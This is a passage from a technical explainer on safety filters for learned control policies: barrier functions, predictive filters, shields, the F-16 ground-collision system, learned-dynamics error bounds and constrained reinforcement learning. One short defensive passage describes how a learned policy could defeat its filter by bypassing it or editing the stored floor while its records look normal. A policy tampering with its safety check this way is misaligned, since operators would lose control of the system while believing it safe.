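2. It searches for a plan of N actions whose first action is as close as possible to the proposed one. Every predicted state must be above the floor, and the last must lie in a small terminal set that the developer already knows how to stay in.
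3. It applies the first action of the plan and keeps the rest as a backup.
4. At the next step it searches again. If it finds nothing new, the rest of the old plan still leads to the terminal set.

The system only has to be able to reach the terminal set, not go there, so a simple set is enough. For the aircraft, the set can be level or climbing flight at or above 100 m.

Suppose the filter plans in one-second steps with N = 5. The aircraft is at 220 m, descending at 40 m/s, and the policy proposes no upward acceleration. That would put the aircraft at 180 m a second later, and four seconds of full upward acceleration from there would level it off at exactly 100 m. Because this plan exists, the filter accepts the proposal. A second later the policy proposes the same again, which would put the aircraft at 140 m, still descending at 40 m/s. No plan works from there, so the filter commands an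 upward acceleration of 10 m/s² instead.

The filter's behaviour depends heavily on the length of the plan, N. With N = 4 the aircraft must be level within four seconds, which at 40 m/s takes full acceleration from the start, so the filter would command full acceleration even at 2,000 m. With N = 3 it would find no plan. As N increases, the set of states with a plan grows towards the viability kernel, but the filter has to finish a larger search at every step. Didier and Zeilinger (2024), in *Approximate predictive control barrier function for discrete-time systems*, reduce this computation by training a function to approximate the result of the search, so that the filter can approve a safe action by evaluating the function once. Their guarantee weakens in proportion to the approximation error, and they tested the method on simulated miniature race cars.

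The filter can instead simulate one fixed manoeuvre, which takes less computation than searching for a plan. If the manoeuvre would bring the system safely into the terminal set, the current state is safe. Hobbs and colleagues note that this works well in a changing environment because the developer only has to update the simulation. However, the longer the manoeuvre takes, the more small errors distort the prediction. The filter also rules out states from which this manoeuvre would fail but another could succeed.

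Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, flew a filter of this type on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16 fighter, in September 2024. Its backup manoeuvre is a level 180-degree turn. The filter simulates this turn from the current state and takes h to be the smallest margin it finds along the way or at the end. It then mixes the two commands:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command, with λ = e^(−βh).

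Here β is a positive constant that sets how early the backup starts to take over. λ rises from near zero deep inside the safe set, where the pilot has nearly full control, to 1 at the edge, where the aircraft follows the backup alone. The mixing doesn't require the gradient of h, which would take a lot of computation for a model with eight state components.

In one test the filter had to keep the aircraft between 18,700 and 22,700 feet. The pilot started just below 21,000 feet and tried to fly through the ceiling and then through the floor, but the aircraft stayed within both limits. The filter passed all 14 test points over five flights. According to Singletary and colleagues, this was the first use of a control barrier function on a full-scale fixed-wing aircraft. The pilot was human, but the filter treats a learned policy's commands the same way. The proof behind the filter applies to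 a simplified model with a point-mass aircraft and no wind.

### Finite systems, and how the designs compare

When a system has a finite number of states and actions, a developer can list the safe actions for each state in advance. Reinforcement-learning researchers often call a filter a shield, especially one used during training, and the classic version works from such a list. In the warehouse from the previous section, counted in whole units, stock must stay between 0 and 4, demand is between 1 and 3, and production is at most 4. Stock plus production must therefore be at least 3, to cover a demand of 3, and at most 5, so that no more than 4 units remain if demand is only 1. The shield permits production of 2, 3 or 4 when stock is 1, and only 0 or 1 when stock is 4. If the policy proposes anything else, the shield replaces it with a permitted number. If the states are continuous, the developer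 must first divide them into cells. An action then counts as safe only if it is safe from every state in the cell, which makes the shield more cautious.

| Design | What the developer must supply | Main computing cost | Caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control barrier function | The dynamics and a valid function h | Finding h; then a small program at each step | Often excludes some safe states; slows the system early |
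| Hamilton–Jacobi reachability | The dynamics, the floor and the action limits | A grid calculation in advance, practical only for few state components | Covers nearly the whole kernel; acts late and abruptly |
| Predictive filter | The dynamics and a small terminal set | A search over N future steps, at every step | Depends on N; approaches the kernel for long plans |
| Discrete shield | A finite model of states, actions and outcomes | Listing safe actions in advance | Depends on how coarse the model is |

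Wabersich and colleagues compared the first three filters on the pendulum. A controller pushed it with full torque in alternating directions for six seconds, which would have broken the limits without a filter. All three kept the pendulum within its limits. The barrier function gave a smooth torque but a noticeably smaller safe set than reachability. The reachability filter intervened less, though its torque still fluctuated rapidly at the edge of the safe set. A predictive filter that looked 20 steps (one second) ahead had the largest safe set and a smooth output, but needed several orders of magnitude more computation during the run. When it looked only two steps ahead, it changed the controller's actions more than any other filter.

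They also calculated that an ideal filter, given every future push by the controller in advance, would override the controller for the first 1.8 seconds and then let all the remaining pushes through unchanged. Real filters lack this information, which causes much of their interference.

### Conditions of the guarantee

Every filter's guarantee holds only if the model and the sensors are correct, the actuators are strong enough, the filter's program has a solution in every state the system reaches, the filter runs often enough, and the policy cannot switch the filter off or edit it.

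If the model is wrong, the safe set is wrong too. Suppose the aircraft can accelerate upward at only 8 m/s². At 180 m and 40 m/s, the filter puts it at the edge of the safe set and commands maximum upward acceleration, but the aircraft needs 100 m to level off and descends to 80 m. A developer can spot this in the flight data, because h falls faster than the filter's calculation permits. A sensor error is harder to notice. If the altimeter reads 20 m too high, the filter correctly keeps the reading above 100 m while the aircraft flies as low as 80 m. The recorded h never turns negative, and only a second instrument would reveal the problem. Wabersich and colleagues assume direct measurements of the state throughout. The next section covers filters that allow for errors in a learned model.

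When actuators are weak or slow, the action that takes place can differ from the one the filter commands. One limit on the VISTA flights required load factor, the acceleration the pilot feels, to stay between 0.2 and 4 g. The filter's command never left this range, but the measured value overshot by fractions of a g because the aircraft took time to respond. The flight model included a delay, but of a simple type that cannot produce overshoot.

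If the program has no solution, the filter has no action to return, and a very small disturbance can cause this. If a gust pushes the aircraft to 178 m at 40 m/s, h is −2 and the barrier condition with α = 0.5 requires 10.25 m/s², more than the aircraft has. A filter needs a rule for this case, such as applying full power. It is better to keep some power in reserve. If the developer builds h for 8 m/s² of acceleration when 10 is available, the edge at 40 m/s moves up to 200 m. A drop to 198 m then requires 8.2 m/s², which the aircraft can supply, and it can still recover from as low as 180 m. The reserve reduces the usable altitude at that speed by 20 m.

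Predictive filters have the same problem. Didier and Zeilinger report that strict limits often leave them without a solution in practice, because of sensor errors or effects missing from the model. Engineers commonly soften the limits, letting the plan exceed them with a penalty. In general, this removes the guarantee as soon as the system is outside its limits. Didier and Zeilinger build on an earlier method that restores part of the guarantee. The filter first finds the smallest violation it can achieve, then plans a return to the safe set. The drawback is that it must solve two optimisation problems at every step.

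The filter must also recalculate often enough. At 220 m, with the aircraft descending at 40 m/s, it requires an upward acceleration of 5 m/s². If the aircraft holds that acceleration for three seconds before the next check, it will be at 122.5 m and still descending at 25 m/s. It will need 31.25 m to level off but have only 22.5 m above the floor, so it will break the floor by almost 9 m. With a check every second, the filter would have raised the required acceleration to about 7 m/s² after the first second. When sampling is too slow, h can be well above zero at one check and negative at the next. The simulations inside a filter have the same weakness. Hobbs and colleagues note that testing a predicted path at separate points does not strictly prove that it stays in the safe set between them, although they consider it sufficient for most practical purposes.

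Finally, the proof assumes that every action passes through the filter and that the filter stays the same. The guarantee doesn't cover a policy that can send commands directly to the actuators or write to the memory where the floor is stored. If the policy changes the floor from 100 to 0, the filter will enforce 0 and its records will look normal. Training can have the same effect without any such access if the developer adjusts the filter's parameters together with the policy's. The usual protection is to run the filter as a separate component that has its own access to the sensors and that neither the policy nor its training process can modify.

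### Jitter and standstill

A filter can keep the floor and still make the system useless. If the filter switches abruptly, the usual problem is jitter at the boundary. The filter pushes the state inward and returns control to the policy, which pushes it outward again, many times a second. The simplest filter in the pendulum comparison switched to a stabilising controller for 0.01 seconds at a time, and the torque chattered between that controller's command and the policy's. In theory, such a filter could switch infinitely often in a finite time, and then the mathematical description of the motion breaks down. Holding the safe action for longer reduces the chatter but takes more control away from the policy. Barrier functions and blended commands avoid most of the chatter by intervening gradually.

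A filter can bring a robot to a standstill because it chooses the permitted action closest to the proposed one. For example, a robot may have to reach a charger directly behind a round pillar, with a policy that always proposes driving straight at the charger at 1 m/s. A barrier function with α = 0.5 limits the speed of approach to half the remaining distance per second, so the robot starts to slow down 2 m from the pillar and ends up almost motionless in front of it. Driving round the pillar would be safe, but the permitted action closest to driving straight ahead is always driving straight ahead more slowly. The value of h stays positive throughout, so a developer will notice the problem only by measuring progress as well as safety, for example by recording how long the filter has been changing the policy's actions. The remedy has to come from the policy or a route planner, since the filter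 only keeps the robot from hitting the pillar.

### The F-16's ground collision system

The US Air Force has used a filter with a literal floor since 2014. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) prevents F-16 pilots from flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground, which can happen when they lose consciousness, become disoriented or concentrate too hard on a target. Such crashes account for 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Weber (2024) in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*.

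Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* describes a system that combines the aircraft's position, its performance and a stored terrain map to predict whether the aircraft is about to hit the ground. If so, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g. In the terms used here, it is a switching filter with one fixed backup manoeuvre. It waits until the last moment because fighter pilots often have to fly low. Under a rule quoted by Air Combat Command, it should activate only when necessary to avoid a collision. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that testers flew 141 hours and carried out about 1,600 automatic recoveries before the Air Force put the system into service.

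Hobbs and colleagues describe a student pilot who passed out over Arizona in May 2016 during a turn at nearly 9 g. His aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor radioed him three times to recover. At about the time of the third call, the system took over, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

The automatic ground collision avoidance system has saved at least 13 pilots and 12 aircraft, according to Tal Galaor, the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division. She gave these figures when she announced that Israel's F-16s would receive the system, as reported in NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2 December 2026). Lockheed Martin's page has the same totals. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and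 11 aircraft. The Mobility Forum's *Software Saves Lives* (2022) also lists 11 aircraft but quotes an official who said 15 people were alive because of the system. The US Navy is about to install it on its Super Hornet and Growler jets, according to Aviation Week.

These figures are good evidence that the filter works, but they do not amount to a guarantee. A count of saves leaves out any crash that the system failed to prevent. The Air Force Research Laboratory says that the system can prevent 98 per cent of F-16 deaths from flying into the ground, which leaves one in fifty. The system relies on GPS and a digital terrain map, according to the laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life-saving collision avoidance technology*, so an error in either can put the floor in the wrong place. It also does nothing about collisions with other aircraft, which cause about 24 per cent of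 F-16 losses. The pilot can override it, which is a deliberate choice for a trained human, but giving a learned policy the same override would remove the guarantee.

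## Allowing for error when the dynamics are learned

The aircraft in the previous section was descending at 40 m/s when it pulled up at 180 m. It fell 20 m below its floor because the filter used an upward acceleration of 10 m/s² when the true value was 8 m/s². A network that learns this value from flight data can also overestimate it, and the aircraft will still pass every check until the pull-up begins.

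A guarantee needs a lower bound on the true acceleration, which may be quite different from the best estimate. If the developer can prove that the aircraft always manages at least 7.5 m/s², it needs at most 1,600/15 m, or about 107 m, to level off from a 40 m/s descent. The safe set at that speed then begins at about 207 m. With the true acceleration of 8 m/s², it would begin at 200 m, so the uncertainty removes about 7 m of usable altitude.

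### How far an error can push the system

In most systems the worst case is harder to find than a single low acceleration. Barrier functions give a general way to account for it. The filter chooses an action for which dh/dt ≥ −αh, but it calculates dh/dt from the learned model. If the true rate can be lower than the calculated one by up to ε, the real system satisfies only

dh/dt ≥ −αh − ε.

Let s = h + ε/α. Since ε/α is constant, s changes at the same rate as h, and the right-hand side equals −αs. So ds/dt ≥ −αs, which is the ordinary barrier condition applied to s. If s starts at zero or above, it stays there, and therefore

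h(t) ≥ −ε/α at all times.

With an error of 2 units per second and α = 0.5 per second, h can fall to −4. To keep h at or above zero, the developer has to set the floor 4 units higher by running the filter on h − 4.

*Parameterized Barrier Functions to Guarantee Safety under Uncertainty* (2023) describes another common method, which adds a compensation term ε to the filter's condition, so that the calculated rate must satisfy dh/dt ≥ −αh + ε. If ε is constant, this is the same as raising the floor by ε/α, because −α(h − ε/α) = −αh + ε. If the model is accurate in some states and poor in others, ε can vary with the state, whereas a raised floor has to cover the largest error everywhere.

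*Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions* (Kolathaya and Ames, 2018) proves a general version of this bound for disturbances that add to the control action. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2016) shows that the original safe set remains forward invariant under small errors that shrink to zero at its edge. If small errors persist at the edge, only a larger set is invariant, as in the calculation above.

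A larger α reduces the loss. With α = 2, the same error causes a loss of 1 unit instead of 4. However, the filter then intervenes later and more sharply, so it needs faster actuators and more frequent checks.

The bound also requires that the system can meet the barrier condition slightly outside the safe set, down to h = −ε/α. The aircraft with the wrong model cannot, because below the edge of the safe set the condition requires an acceleration of more than 10 m/s², which is impossible even in the learned model. When the pull-up begins at 180 m, the calculated dh/dt is 0 and the true rate is −8 m/s. The error is largest at this point and shrinks as the descent slows, so the formula with α = 0.5 gives a loss of at most 16 m, but the aircraft ends up 20 m below the floor. A developer who wants to rely on ε/α has to design h to keep some acceleration in reserve.

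The effect of the error must stay limited as well. Kolathaya and Ames give the example ẋ = −x + x²u, where x must not exceed 2. With u = 0, the state moves safely toward zero. But if a disturbance starts adding 1 to u when x = 2, x becomes infinite in about 0.7 time units, because the effect of the disturbance grows with x². With the controller u = −x², their bound guarantees that x stays at or below 2.25 under the same disturbance.

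### Where the error bound comes from

The strongest promise comes from a worst-case bound. Lindemann, Robey and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Robust Output Control Barrier Functions from Safe Expert Demonstrations*, assume that the developer has a model of the dynamics ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u and knows limits Δf and Δg on its errors in f and g at every state. The error in dh/dt is then at most

ε = ‖∇h(x)‖ (Δf(x) + Δg(x)‖u‖).

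The last term means that a strong action can be riskier than a gentle one when its effect is uncertain. If the limits are correct, the guarantee is certain. But measurements alone cannot establish the limits, because the error could be larger at a state nobody has measured, so the developer also needs some knowledge of the physics.

A Gaussian process makes a weaker assumption and gives a probabilistic promise. This statistical model predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each state and action, and σ is small near existing measurements. Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning*, use the bound

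|f(x, u) − μ(x, u)| ≤ √β σ(x, u),

where f is now the whole rule for the next state. With probability at least 1 − δ, this holds for all states and actions and after every update. The factor β depends on the data, the noise and a number B that limits how irregular the true dynamics can be. The developer has to supply B, and the measurements can't confirm it. A wing that stalls beyond a certain angle loses lift abruptly, for example, and data from gentle flight may give no sign of this.

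A third approach, conformal prediction, sets a margin using the model's errors on data that the developer kept out of training. The developer sorts n of these errors from smallest to largest and takes the one in position (n + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up, as the margin. With 199 errors and δ = 0.05, this is the 190th, and the next error will exceed it with a probability of at most 5 per cent. The method requires no assumption about how smooth the dynamics are, but the new case must come from the same distribution as the held-out cases.

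*Reachability Barrier Networks* (2025) applies this method to a learned safety value by subtracting the margin from the network's output. *Certifiable Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Control-Affine Dynamics Approximation* (2026) applies a version of the method to a learned dynamics model, so that the barrier condition holds at a given step with a chosen probability.

Extending a guarantee about one step to a whole run takes a lot of data. To guarantee a 99 per cent chance of completing 1,000 steps without assuming that the errors are independent, the developer needs a failure probability of at most 0.00001 per step. With standard conformal prediction, that requires at least 99,999 held-out errors. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) calibrates on whole runs instead, so a 99 per cent guarantee requires at least 99 held-out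 runs. The guarantee covers only runs like those used for calibration, so the developer has to calibrate again if a training update changes how the system behaves.

| Source of the bound | What has to be true | Promise |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case limits | The error never exceeds the stated limit at any state or action | Certain |
| Gaussian process | The true dynamics fit the chosen type of function, and B and the noise level are not set too low | Holds at all states and after all updates together, with probability at least 1 − δ |
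| Held-out errors | New cases come from the same distribution as the held-out ones | Holds for one new case or one new run, with probability at least 1 − δ |

Learned perception adds another source of error. If a camera network estimates the aircraft's descent speed at 38 m/s when it is really 40, the filter overestimates h by about 8 m even with a perfect flight model. In *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020) account for this error by adding a margin to the filter's condition. The margin equals the largest possible error in the estimated state multiplied by limits on how fast the condition's terms can change from state to state, and it also grows with the strength of the action. In *Safety Under State Uncertainty*, Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2025) propose a robust barrier function that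 a developer can design without knowing the size of the estimation error.

### Proving a learned barrier function

If nobody can write down a formula for h, a developer can train a network to represent it. Training usually penalises the network at sampled states where the barrier condition fails. He, Shi and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Learning to Safety* that a function trained this way is not guaranteed to be valid. The condition has to hold at every state, including those between the samples.

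A limit on how fast the condition can change closes this gap. Let q(x) be the amount by which the best available action beats the barrier condition:

q(x) = max over u of ∇h(x)·f(x, u) + αh(x).

The condition holds at x when q(x) ≥ 0. Suppose that every state lies within a distance r of some sample, and that q has Lipschitz constant L, so it changes by at most L per unit of distance. If xᵢ is the sample nearest to x, then

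q(x) ≥ q(xᵢ) − Lr.

So if q is at least Lr at every sample, it is at least zero everywhere. The margin Lr that the network needs at each sample is smaller when the samples are closer together.

The number of samples this needs grows rapidly with the number of state components. If each component ranges from 0 to 1, L is 10, and the network passes the check at every sample by a margin of 0.1, then r can be at most 0.01. A square grid that fine needs about 5,000 points for two components and about 3.5 trillion for six.

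Finding L is also difficult. A developer can calculate an upper limit on L for a network from its weights, but this limit is often very loose. For unknown dynamics, the steepest change in the data gives only a lower limit. He and colleagues call estimating these constants non-trivial and warn that the method can be too cautious when samples are sparse. Lindemann and colleagues state conditions of this type for barrier functions learned from demonstrations of safe behaviour. They tested their method in the driving simulator CARLA, using camera images.

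Verification software instead bounds the network's output over a whole box of states at once. If the lower bound on q is at least zero, the entire box passes. Otherwise the software splits the box and tries again, a procedure called branch and bound. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) passes linear upper and lower bounds through the network, so it can verify larger networks than earlier logic-based solvers could. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) runs branch and bound on graphics processors for a related type of certificate, which shows that a system settles at a target state. The method worked on six simulated systems, but the computation it requires still grows rapidly with the number of state components.

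Statistical methods can handle systems with far more state components, but they prove less. *SCORE* (2026) estimates, with a stated level of confidence, the region of starting states from which a system settles at its target. It completed its procedure on a linear test system with 500 state components. A method that combined a neural network with a logic-based solver could handle only two components within a ten-minute limit.

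### A proof for a neural controller with 56 states

Harapanahalli and Coogan (2026), in *Certified Robust Invariant Polytope Training in Neural Controlled ODEs*, prove invariance for a neural controller without a separate barrier function. They choose a flat-sided region and bound the velocity across each face, for every state on that face and every permitted disturbance. If the bounds show that no velocity points outward, the region is forward invariant by Nagumo's theorem. A single evaluation checks all the faces, so the test can be part of the training objective and run again after each update.

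Whether a controller can keep a system inside a region depends partly on the region's shape. Suppose a controller sets the acceleration of an object, and both position x₁ and velocity x₂ must stay between −1 and 1. No controller can make this square invariant, because an object at position 1 with a positive velocity always leaves it. The researchers add the limit −1 ≤ x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1, which cuts off two corners, so the velocity at position 1 must be zero or negative. With acceleration −2x₁ − 3x₂, the sum x₁ + x₂ changes at a rate of −2 on the upper slanted side, so the state moves back inside. The state can't leave through the other sides either.

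The largest test was a simulated line of 28 vehicles, each with a position and a velocity, which makes 56 state components. Every vehicle used a copy of the same small network, and the effect of each control action could vary by 10 per cent. Setting up the software took 478 seconds and training took 1,040 seconds, about 25 minutes in total.

The researchers also compared their method with an earlier one, FI-ODE, on a simulated Segway with three state components and a 2 per cent uncertainty in each physical parameter. Their method took 150 seconds, compared with 2,758 for FI-ODE. But the region their method certified had only about one-hundredth of the volume of FI-ODE's, so the guarantee covered far fewer starting states. Both tests assumed known equations with bounded uncertainty. To use the method with a learned model, a developer would first need an error bound of the kind described above.

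### Replacing the model while the system runs

A developer can retrain the policy behind a fixed filter as often as necessary, but retraining the dynamics model changes the filter's safe set. Suppose the aircraft is at 190 m, descending at 40 m/s, with a filter based on an upward acceleration of 10 m/s². If the developer then learns from new data that the true value is 8 m/s², the safe set at that speed begins at 200 m instead of 180 m. The aircraft is already outside it, so no filter can now keep it above the floor. The old guarantee was never valid, because it relied on too high an acceleration.

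If the first model has a valid error bound, better data can only enlarge the safe set. Raising the proven acceleration from 7.5 to 7.8 m/s² lowers the limit at 40 m/s from about 207 m to about 203 m, and every state that was safe before is still safe. Prajapat and colleagues apply this idea to learned dynamics. After each update, their algorithm keeps only the candidate models that satisfy every error bound so far. The set of candidates never grows, so a plan that was safe for all the old candidates is also safe for all the remaining ones.

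This works only while the true dynamics stay the same. If ice on the wings reduces the maximum acceleration from 8 to 7 m/s², the old lower bound of 7.5 becomes wrong, and more data cannot correct it as long as the old bound is kept. The developer has to allow for such changes from the start or discard old bounds when conditions change, which may shrink the safe set.

Retraining a barrier network may also add some states to its safe set and remove others, even if both versions are valid. In that case, the developer should switch to the new filter only when the current state is inside the new safe set. Until then, the old filter can keep the system safe.

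### Exploring from a small safe set

To enlarge the safe set, the system has to collect data without going below the floor. Suppose that at first the developer can prove only 4 m/s² of upward acceleration. At 40 m/s, the safe set then begins at 300 m. Test pilots can practise full pull-ups that start above that altitude without risk of reaching 100 m. If the measurements, together with a valid error bound, show that the aircraft always manages at least 7.5 m/s², the safe set begins at about 207 m instead.

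SageDynX, an algorithm by Prajapat and colleagues, automates this for systems it can't reset after each trial. Every plan has to keep the system within its limits and bring it back to a known safe set under all the candidate models. To learn something new, at least one candidate must also predict that the plan will pass through a state where the candidates disagree by more than a set amount. If the real system follows that predicted path closely, the algorithm measures the dynamics near that state. If the system strays far from the path, the difference shows that the candidate that predicted it was inaccurate somewhere along the way. Either way, the data rule out some candidates.

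After each measurement, the system can plan again from its current state instead of returning to the safe set, as long as a safe way back still exists. A proof shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the system stays within its limits throughout and stops exploring after a finite number of updates. The proof requires a known safe set to start from, in addition to the Gaussian-process assumptions. The algorithm can't be expected to find safe behaviour that it could reach only by trying unsafe behaviour first.

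The researchers also prove that, when measurements are noisy, any algorithm with a comparable performance guarantee needs a number of samples that grows at least in proportion to 1/(tolerance)². Halving the tolerance therefore at least quadruples this minimum.

The tests of SageDynX used a simulated drone with six state components and a simulated racing car with four, with ten random seeds for each. The drone had to trace a heart shape despite unknown aerodynamic effects, and the car had to follow a track. One comparison method never updated its model. Another explored for 500 steps with the drone and 1,000 with the car before trying to follow the path. Each method's score was its accumulated distance from the path taken by a controller that knew the true dynamics. SageDynX's score was about one-tenth of the other methods' scores in both tests. Computing a control sequence for the car took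 about 32 milliseconds, which is fast enough for use during a run.

### When no action passes the check

A large error bound can leave the filter with no acceptable action. At 220 m and 40 m/s, the exact model with α = 0.5 requires at least 5 m/s² of upward acceleration. An error bound of ε raises this to 5 + ε/4. If ε exceeds 20 m/s, the filter requires more than the 10 m/s² available, even though the aircraft may be well inside its true safe set.

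The simplest remedy is a backup controller that the developer has proved safe under every candidate model, such as an early pull-up. A predictive filter can instead follow the rest of its last valid plan, provided that the plan allowed for model error. He et al. first tighten the limits on the state and then relax the filter's condition, so the system may cross the tightened limit slightly without crossing the real one, much as a floor set 4 units higher allows for an error of 4 units.

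*Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration* (Capone, Cosner and colleagues, 2025) describes a safety filter that experiments when no action passes its check. The filter uses a Gaussian process to compute a lower and an upper estimate of dh/dt for each action. It normally accepts an action only if the lower estimate meets the barrier condition with a small margin. If none does, it takes the action with the highest upper estimate, which would be the safest if every action's true dh/dt equalled its upper estimate. It applies that action briefly, measures the result, updates the model and checks again.

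If an action fails to move the system away from danger, its result still improves the model. There is a proven upper limit on the number of experiments needed before a safe action passes the check again. Because the state's speed is also limited, the system can complete all the experiments before h reaches zero if each one is short enough. This guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − δ.

In a simulated cruise-control task, the filter began with no model of the car and often had no acceptable action at first. After about 6 seconds it had enough data to work normally, and the car kept a safe distance throughout the 100-second run. With a partial model of a simulated quadcopter, the filter had enough data after about 2 seconds. Both runs used a sampling time of 10 microseconds, or 100,000 measurements per second, which is much faster than most robots' control loops. In another 100 simulations,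 run from different starting states at several sampling rates, the method sometimes failed at low rates, though less often than choosing actions at random.

The method needs no backup controller, but it needs a barrier function that is valid for the true dynamics with some margin. For the aircraft, a function that assumes an acceleration of 10 m/s² would not be valid if the true value were 8. Even if the system quickly learned the correct acceleration, an aircraft already at 180 m and descending at 40 m/s would still break the floor.

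## Putting the floor into the training objective

A developer who lacks the model and the safe set that a filter needs can still write the floor into the training objective. The simplest way is a penalty, which subtracts a fixed multiple of the violation from the reward. The alternative is a multiplier that is adjusted during training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes this multiplier as a learned weight on violations. The weight rises while the safety cost is above its limit and can fall once the policy is safely cautious.

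### Constrained Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process is the usual formal model in reinforcement learning. It consists of states, actions, the probabilities of each next state, and a reward for every step. A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost for every step and a limit d on the expected total. To express a floor, the developer can set the cost to 1 at every step where h(x) < 0 and to 0 everywhere else. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, write the problem as

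maximise J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d,

where J(π) = E[Σ γᵗrₜ] and J_C(π) = E[Σ γᵗcₜ].

Here t counts steps within a run, r is the reward, c is the cost and E is the average over runs. The discount factor γ is slightly below 1 and gives later steps less weight. With γ = 0.99, a violation at step 100 counts about 0.37 times as much as one at the start, and a violation at step 500 counts less than 0.01 times as much. A developer who cares equally about early and late violations should not discount the cost.

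The multiplier method combines reward and cost in one expression, J − λ(J_C − d), known as the Lagrangian. The multiplier λ is never negative. Each round of training applies two update rules:

θₖ₊₁ = θₖ + η(∇J(θₖ) − λₖ∇J_C(θₖ))

λₖ₊₁ = max(0, λₖ + α(J_C(θₖ) − d)).

The first rule adjusts the weights to increase reward and reduce cost, and λ sets how much a unit of cost counts against a unit of reward. The second raises λ when the cost is above the limit and lowers it when the cost is below. The constant α sets how fast λ changes.

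### A floor on one parameter

Suppose a system has a single weight θ and a safety score s = 2 − θ. The floor is 1, so θ must not exceed 1. Training minimises the task loss (θ − 2)²/2, which pulls θ towards 2, where the score is 0. Training starts at θ = 0, with a score of 2.

The developer first tries the penalty (9/2)·max(0, 1 − s)². Below the floor, 1 − s is the same as θ − 1, so the slope of the total loss is

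(θ − 2) + 9(θ − 1).

Training settles where this is zero, at θ = 1.1, so the final score is 0.9. The penalty has no slope at the floor, so it pushes back against the task only when the score is below 1. With a strength of c instead of 9, the score settles at c/(1 + c). A strength of 99 gives 0.99, and no finite strength gives 1. Stronger penalties also need smaller training steps. If the step size η is above 2/(1 + c), θ jumps back and forth instead of settling. That limit is 0.2 for a strength of 9 and 0.02 for a strength of 99.

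An unsquared penalty, c·max(0, 1 − s), can hold the score at exactly 1 if c is at least 1, because that is how hard the task pulls on θ at the floor. With c = 0.8, the score settles at 0.8. In a real system, the developer doesn't know the required strength in advance, and it can change during training. Achiam and colleagues tried several fixed penalties on a simulated four-legged robot that earned reward for running in a circle but had to stay inside a safe area. With a penalty coefficient of 1, the robot spent far too much time outside the safe area. With a coefficient of 5, it never learned to earn any reward.

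A multiplier finds the required strength by itself. Let λ start at 0 and move at the same rate as θ, and treat training as continuous. While the score is above 1, λ stays at 0 and θ = 2 − 2e^(−t), where t is now training time. The score reaches the floor at t = ln 2, or about 0.69, and at that moment θ is still rising at a rate of 1. Let x = θ − 1 be the shortfall below the floor. From then on,

ẋ = 1 − x − λ and λ̇ = x.

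Differentiating the first equation and substituting the second gives

ẍ + ẋ + x = 0,

which is the equation of a damped spring. Measured from the moment the score crosses the floor, the solution is

x(t) = (2/√3) e^(−t/2) sin(√3t/2).

The shortfall peaks at t = 2π/(3√3) ≈ 1.21, where x = e^(−π/(3√3)) ≈ 0.55 and the score has fallen to about 0.45.

The score falls this far because the correction comes late. Holding the score at the floor requires λ = 1, but λ rises only while the score is below the floor, at a rate equal to the shortfall. When the score reaches its lowest point, λ is still only 0.45. The score returns to 1 about 3.6 time units after it first crossed the floor, and by then λ has overshot to 1.16. This pushes the score up to 1.09, λ falls again, and the score dips a second time, to about 0.985. The swings shrink, and the score settles at 1.

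Starting λ at its correct value of 1 does not prevent the dip. λ falls while the score is above the floor and is down to 0.45 by the time the score reaches 1. The score then falls to about 0.70.

### What the proofs promise

The proofs behind multiplier methods cover only the policy at convergence, as Achiam and colleagues point out. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) adds that convergence proofs have relied on a multiplier that moves more slowly than the policy. A slower multiplier makes the violations during training worse. In the one-parameter example, a multiplier four times slower doesn't oscillate, but the score falls to 0.26 before it recovers.

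The assumptions are also hard to meet with a neural network. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proves that its method's multipliers converge and that any policy its training converges to is optimal. It assumes that the reward is a concave function of the policy, that the cost is a convex function of the policy, and that the networks can represent the required functions exactly. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) doesn't assume convexity, but it proves only that training approaches a point where small changes to the weights no longer help and any remaining violation of an approximate constraint is small.

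Even a policy that exactly meets its limit does so only on average, so individual runs can exceed it. *Saute RL* (2022) reports the spread of safety costs for a simulated car during training. With a standard multiplier, the average cost per run was 16.65, but the worst tenth of runs had costs of at least 51 and the worst hundredth at least 64. A more elaborate multiplier reduced the average to 13.72 but raised the cost of the worst hundredth to at least 83. A developer who compared only the averages would have picked the version with the worse extreme runs.

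Rare violations cause a further problem, because training has to estimate the expected cost from a limited number of runs. If one run in 1,000 ends in a serious accident and each update uses 100 runs, about nine updates in ten will include no accident, and λ will go down in each of them.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues try to get closer to a floor in every state by training a second network that gives each state its own multiplier. They argue that a single multiplier makes the policy too cautious in safe states and not cautious enough in dangerous ones. But a network spreads each correction to neighbouring states, which makes the oscillation worse. They reduce the oscillation by adding a quadratic penalty and by training the network towards a calculated target value. In eight simulated tasks with five training runs each, their method balanced reward and safety better overall than the methods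 they compared it with. They relaxed the strict limit of zero to 0.1 to keep the policies from becoming too cautious, so the trained system did not have to meet the floor in every state.

### Making the multiplier react sooner

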